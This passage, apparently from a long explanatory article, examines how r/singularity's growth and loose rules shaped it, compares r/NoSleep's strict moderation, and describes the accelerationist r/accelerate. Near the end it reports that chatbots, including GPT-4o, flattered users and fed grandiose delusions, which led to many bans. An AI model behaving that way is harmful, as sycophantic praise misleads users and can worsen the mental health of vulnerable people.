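Only the last of these is clearly a drawback of growth, because it leaves more posts without an audience. Scores were about 0.6 points higher in months when moderators removed an unusually large share of comments. Lin and colleagues concluded that the communities stayed much the same. The evidence on scores is weaker than it looks, though, because a comment liked by the same proportion of readers collects more points when there are more readers.

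The study makes it less likely that r/singularity declined simply because it grew, but it isn't conclusive. The ten subreddits covered broad subjects such as books, television and landscape photographs, and Lin and colleagues warn that niche communities may react differently. r/singularity also grew without being made a default, during an AI boom that changed what there was to post about. Lin and colleagues chose their natural experiment to avoid this situation.

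Other research on sudden growth is mixed. In *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill interviewed participants in r/NoSleep, a horror-fiction forum, and concluded that it had absorbed its newcomers without a major incident. r/NoSleep is also one of the ten forums Lin and colleagues studied. r/WallStreetBets may be a closer parallel to r/singularity, because it grew suddenly without becoming a default subreddit. Research summarized in *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of the fast-growing forum r/antiwork, suggests that newcomers to r/WallStreetBets wrote in a noticeably different style from long-term users.

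Even repeating Lin and colleagues' tests exactly on r/singularity could miss what its older members disliked. Posts about Altman's latest remark and posts about life after superintelligence are both far from Reddit's usual subjects, so the forum could replace one with the other and still look distinctive. Counting complaints would also be difficult because "Shitposting" is one of the forum's own labels.

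Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of scores did not separate established users from newcomers, so contented newcomers may have outvoted everyone else. Very few of r/singularity's present members joined before 2023, so posts there could receive excellent scores even if every member from the early years disliked them.

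## Moderation, rules and the split that produced r/accelerate

Votes favour posts the majority likes, but moderators can remove a post regardless of its score. The rules therefore matter most to members whose tastes differ from the majority's, who may include people who joined r/singularity before 2023. In spring 2024, when the forum had about 2.3 million members, its sidebar listed only four rules. The moderators told members to stay on topic, encouraged discussion posts, banned self-promotion and advertising, and asked everyone to be respectful.

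### What the four rules left open

The rule about discussion posts only expressed a preference, so members could still post a link or a picture without comment. Staying on topic was easy too, because the moderators defined the topic as everything to do with the singularity "and related topics, e.g. AI, human enhancement, etc." As AI spread, that definition covered more subjects without anyone rewriting it. The Hive Index's list of posts for November 2026 includes one about an $875 million air-traffic tool from the US aviation regulator and one from a member who had just sold a falling stock.

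The rules on self-promotion and respect leave a lot to a moderator's judgement. In late April 2024, a member praised the founders of Raive, a startup that promised to build royalties for artists into its AI model, and asked whether "Luddites" would now stop being mad. The member had apparently just come across the company, but an employee could have written almost the same post. Some people consider "Luddite" an insult, while others see it as a plain description. A moderator could have removed the post under either rule or decided that it broke neither.

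None of the rules required a particular view of AI. The moderators wrote in the sidebar that the community expected superintelligence soon, but people who thought it was centuries away or wanted AI research stopped could post as freely as accelerationists. The rules also set no standard of evidence. Within a day of the Raive post, one member suggested, sarcastically and without sources, that the US government was hiding advanced AI, and another posted a research paper on running language models faster. Both posts were on topic, and the rules gave moderators no reason to prefer the paper, so votes, which reflect interest more than accuracy, largely decided which post more people saw.

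Moderation could have been strict even with a short list of rules, because Reddit lets moderators attach a longer explanation to each rule, and "on topic" can justify many removals. It is unclear how many moderators r/singularity had or how many posts they removed.

### Changes to the rules

Changes to the forum's description and rules are poorly documented. The one-line description of its topic had the same wording in spring 2024, in Notifier's January 2026 listing and in The Hive Index's November 2026 entry, so the moderators probably did not change it. No earlier or later version of the four rules has turned up.

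By November 2026 members could label a post "Meme" or "Shitposting". Moderators normally define these labels, called flairs, so they had evidently decided to allow jokes and mark them, which also helps readers who dislike jokes skip them. It is unclear when they made that decision.

In January 2025 many subreddits banned links to X after its owner, Elon Musk, made a gesture on the day of the US presidential inauguration that many people called a Nazi salute. *Dozens of Reddit communities are banning links to X* (Morris, 2025) reports that these subreddits included some of Reddit's largest. No record shows whether r/singularity joined them. A ban would have been awkward for a forum that follows AI companies closely, since the rumour that Altman repeated in 2023 had started on X.

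r/singularity's rules in spring 2024 did not mention posts written by AI, which was normal at the time. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) collected the rules of over 300,000 public subreddits and found that rules about AI were still relatively uncommon, though spreading. There is also no known announcement from r/singularity's moderators about AI-written posts, politics or new moderators. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because moderators usually announce changes in ordinary posts, which are easily lost.

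### Regulating conduct: r/NoSleep

Moderators of a fast-growing forum can try to keep its character in two broad ways. They can admit people of all views and regulate how they behave, or they can admit only people with a certain outlook. Hwang and Foote (2021) point out in *Why Do People Participate in Small Online Communities?* that small communities remain very common, even though many of the things people want from an online community, such as information, entertainment and novelty, seem to increase with size. A forum that selects its members gives up some of the benefits of size in exchange for agreement on the basics.

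The horror-fiction forum r/NoSleep regulated conduct very strictly. Commenters must treat every story as true. They may not ask whether it really happened, or even call it a nice story, because praise for the writing breaks the illusion. r/NoSleep had taken four years to reach about 240,000 members when Reddit made it a default subreddit on 7 May 2014. Its membership then doubled in less than a month, and many of the newcomers broke the rule.

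To find out how the forum coped, Kiene and colleagues interviewed 12 participants for an average of 47 minutes each. Four were moderators, including the founder. The others were readers, regular commenters and a writer who had become less active. The researchers sorted the interviews by theme and arrived at three explanations:

- **Moderators enforced the rules strictly and consistently.** There were a dozen of them in May 2014, and the group grew faster afterwards. They discussed drafts of announcements in a private subreddit, so that they could present a united front.
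- **Ordinary members helped.** They downvoted comments that broke the illusion until Reddit hid them, which left the moderators less to do. This worked because members largely agreed on what the forum was for.
- **Software did much of the routine work.** A program called AutoModerator detected simple violations, the comment box displayed a reminder of the rules, and writers could submit only one story every 24 hours.

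After the surge, moderators tightened a rule that stories must be believable, and barred demons and vampires. This annoyed established writers who thought they could make such things convincing. One writer said he contributed less often because of the tighter rules. Another member appreciated the lack of trolling but found the comments unnatural.

Since Kiene and colleagues managed to recruit only one former member, they may have missed the people whom the surge harmed most. They acknowledged this and offered their explanations as propositions for others to test. Kiene and Hill (2017), in *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”*, welcomed the study of ten fast-growing subreddits by Lin and colleagues as such a test, and thought that the propositions had held up. (The "Eternal September" was the flood of newcomers that reached Usenet, an early network of discussion groups,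 when the company America Online connected its customers in the 1990s.)

The study by Lin and colleagues supports this only partly, because they counted removed comments but did not measure members' sense of community or the effect of the software. They also credited strong moderation with keeping complaints low, but their regression showed only that scores were clearly higher in months of heavy moderation, while the share of complaints was not significantly lower.

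Their data also suggest that r/NoSleep's moderators had an easier task than its membership implies. The number of people who commented each month jumped when the forum became a default, but grew by only 8 percent over the following year, while in r/DataIsBeautiful it tripled. Lin and colleagues propose a simple model to explain the difference. If *c* new people start commenting each month and a fraction *p* of existing commenters leave, the number of commenters settles at *c*/*p*. With 10,000 newcomers a month and a fifth of commenters leaving, it settles at 50,000, even if membership keeps growing.

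In this model, rules that drive people away raise *p* and leave the forum with fewer commenters. Kiene and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia that linked stronger enforcement to fewer newcomers staying. They warn that methods that work during a surge may not work once growth slows, and may be hard to change by then.

r/singularity's moderators had the same voting system and could use AutoModerator, but they had no rule as easy to apply as r/NoSleep's. Anyone can see whether a comment treats a horror story as fiction. Whether a post about Nvidia belongs in a forum on the singularity is a matter of opinion, and members who disagree will vote in opposite directions. r/singularity's membership also grew about tenfold in 2023, so around nine in ten members at the end of that year had joined within the past twelve months. There were few older members to teach them the forum's customs.

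### Selecting by outlook: r/accelerate

r/accelerate began as an alternative to r/Futurology as well as to r/singularity, according to Latin Times. It existed by about May 2025, when its moderators announced a series of bans. Its founder and exact starting date are uncertain, and so is its present size. It is also unclear whether any of r/singularity's moderators were involved. Anyone can start a subreddit, and joining a new one does not mean leaving the old one.

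Notifier's January 2026 list of forums similar to r/singularity includes two accelerationist forums but doesn't name them. One had 125 members and barred "decels or neutrals" (decels are people who want to slow AI development). The other had 30,911 members and barred "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs". The smaller forum is probably not r/accelerate, because r/accelerate's moderators had banned almost 125 people by then. The larger one could be r/accelerate, but the list doesn't confirm it.

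If it is, r/accelerate took few members from r/singularity. All 30,911 would be less than one percent of r/singularity's membership, and their departure could explain only about two percent of the drop in its yearly membership gain between 2024 and 2025. Starting an alternative forum is also much easier than attracting members to it. Of the twenty forums on Notifier's list, ten had fewer than ten members.

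The people who run the 125-member forum justify its rule by complaining that r/singularity, r/technology, r/Futurology and r/artificial had become "overpopulated", by which they evidently meant that too many members disagreed with them. The larger forum's moderators call it an "epistemic community", which suggests a group that reasons from shared assumptions. People who agree that AI should advance quickly can then discuss how to make that happen without defending the premise in every thread.

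Reddit's voting system strengthens the accelerationists' case for a separate forum. They can post in an open forum, but if they are a minority there, the majority can downvote their posts out of sight. The same argument would justify a separate forum for people who fear AI, or for any other minority.

r/singularity's moderators do not seem to have published a defence of admitting everyone, but the sidebar implies one. They wanted people to take deliberate action so that the singularity benefits humanity, and some people think the right action is to slow down. A forum that bans them can't weigh that option properly. Critics are also useful to enthusiasts, because they notice faults in demonstrations that everyone else admires. Where moderators ban opponents of AI, a member who spots a fault has to consider whether pointing it out will look like opposition.

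### The bans of 2025

r/accelerate selected its members by outlook, but its moderators still had to judge posts. 404 Media reported in *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* that the moderators announced that they had been quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. One moderator said they had banned "over 100" people for this reason and noted an "uptick" that month. Latin Times placed all of these bans in "recent weeks", but the moderator's figure, as 404 Media reported it, has no starting date.

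The moderator blamed large language models, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" (glazing is slang for excessive flattery). A user who describes a grand idea to a chatbot may receive praise and return with a grander one. OpenAI had recently admitted that its model GPT-4o gave overly supportive and insincere answers because the company had focused too much on short-term user feedback. Some mental health professionals warned that people prone to psychosis might be especially vulnerable to a chatbot's human tone. On r/accelerate, users who posted grand ideas encouraged by chatbots became known as "Neural Howlround" posters, after a self-published paper about feedback loops in AI that had not been peer reviewed.

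The moderators were judging strangers by their posts, so their figure is a count of bans and only weak evidence of how many people were ill. The bans do show a weakness in selecting members by outlook, since a rule against opponents of AI could not have kept out these users, who were extremely enthusiastic about it. A forum without sceptics may even have attracted them, because fewer people would contradict them, but there are no comparable figures from r/singularity to test this.

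r/singularity's four rules would not have settled such cases either. A post announcing a machine god is on topic and can be perfectly respectful. Strange ideas are also part of the forum's ordinary business. In April 2024 one member compared the creation of a self-aware AI to cell division, and added that the metaphor was probably not accurate. The users whom r/accelerate banned seem to have lacked that kind of doubt, and a moderator can only look for it one post at a time.
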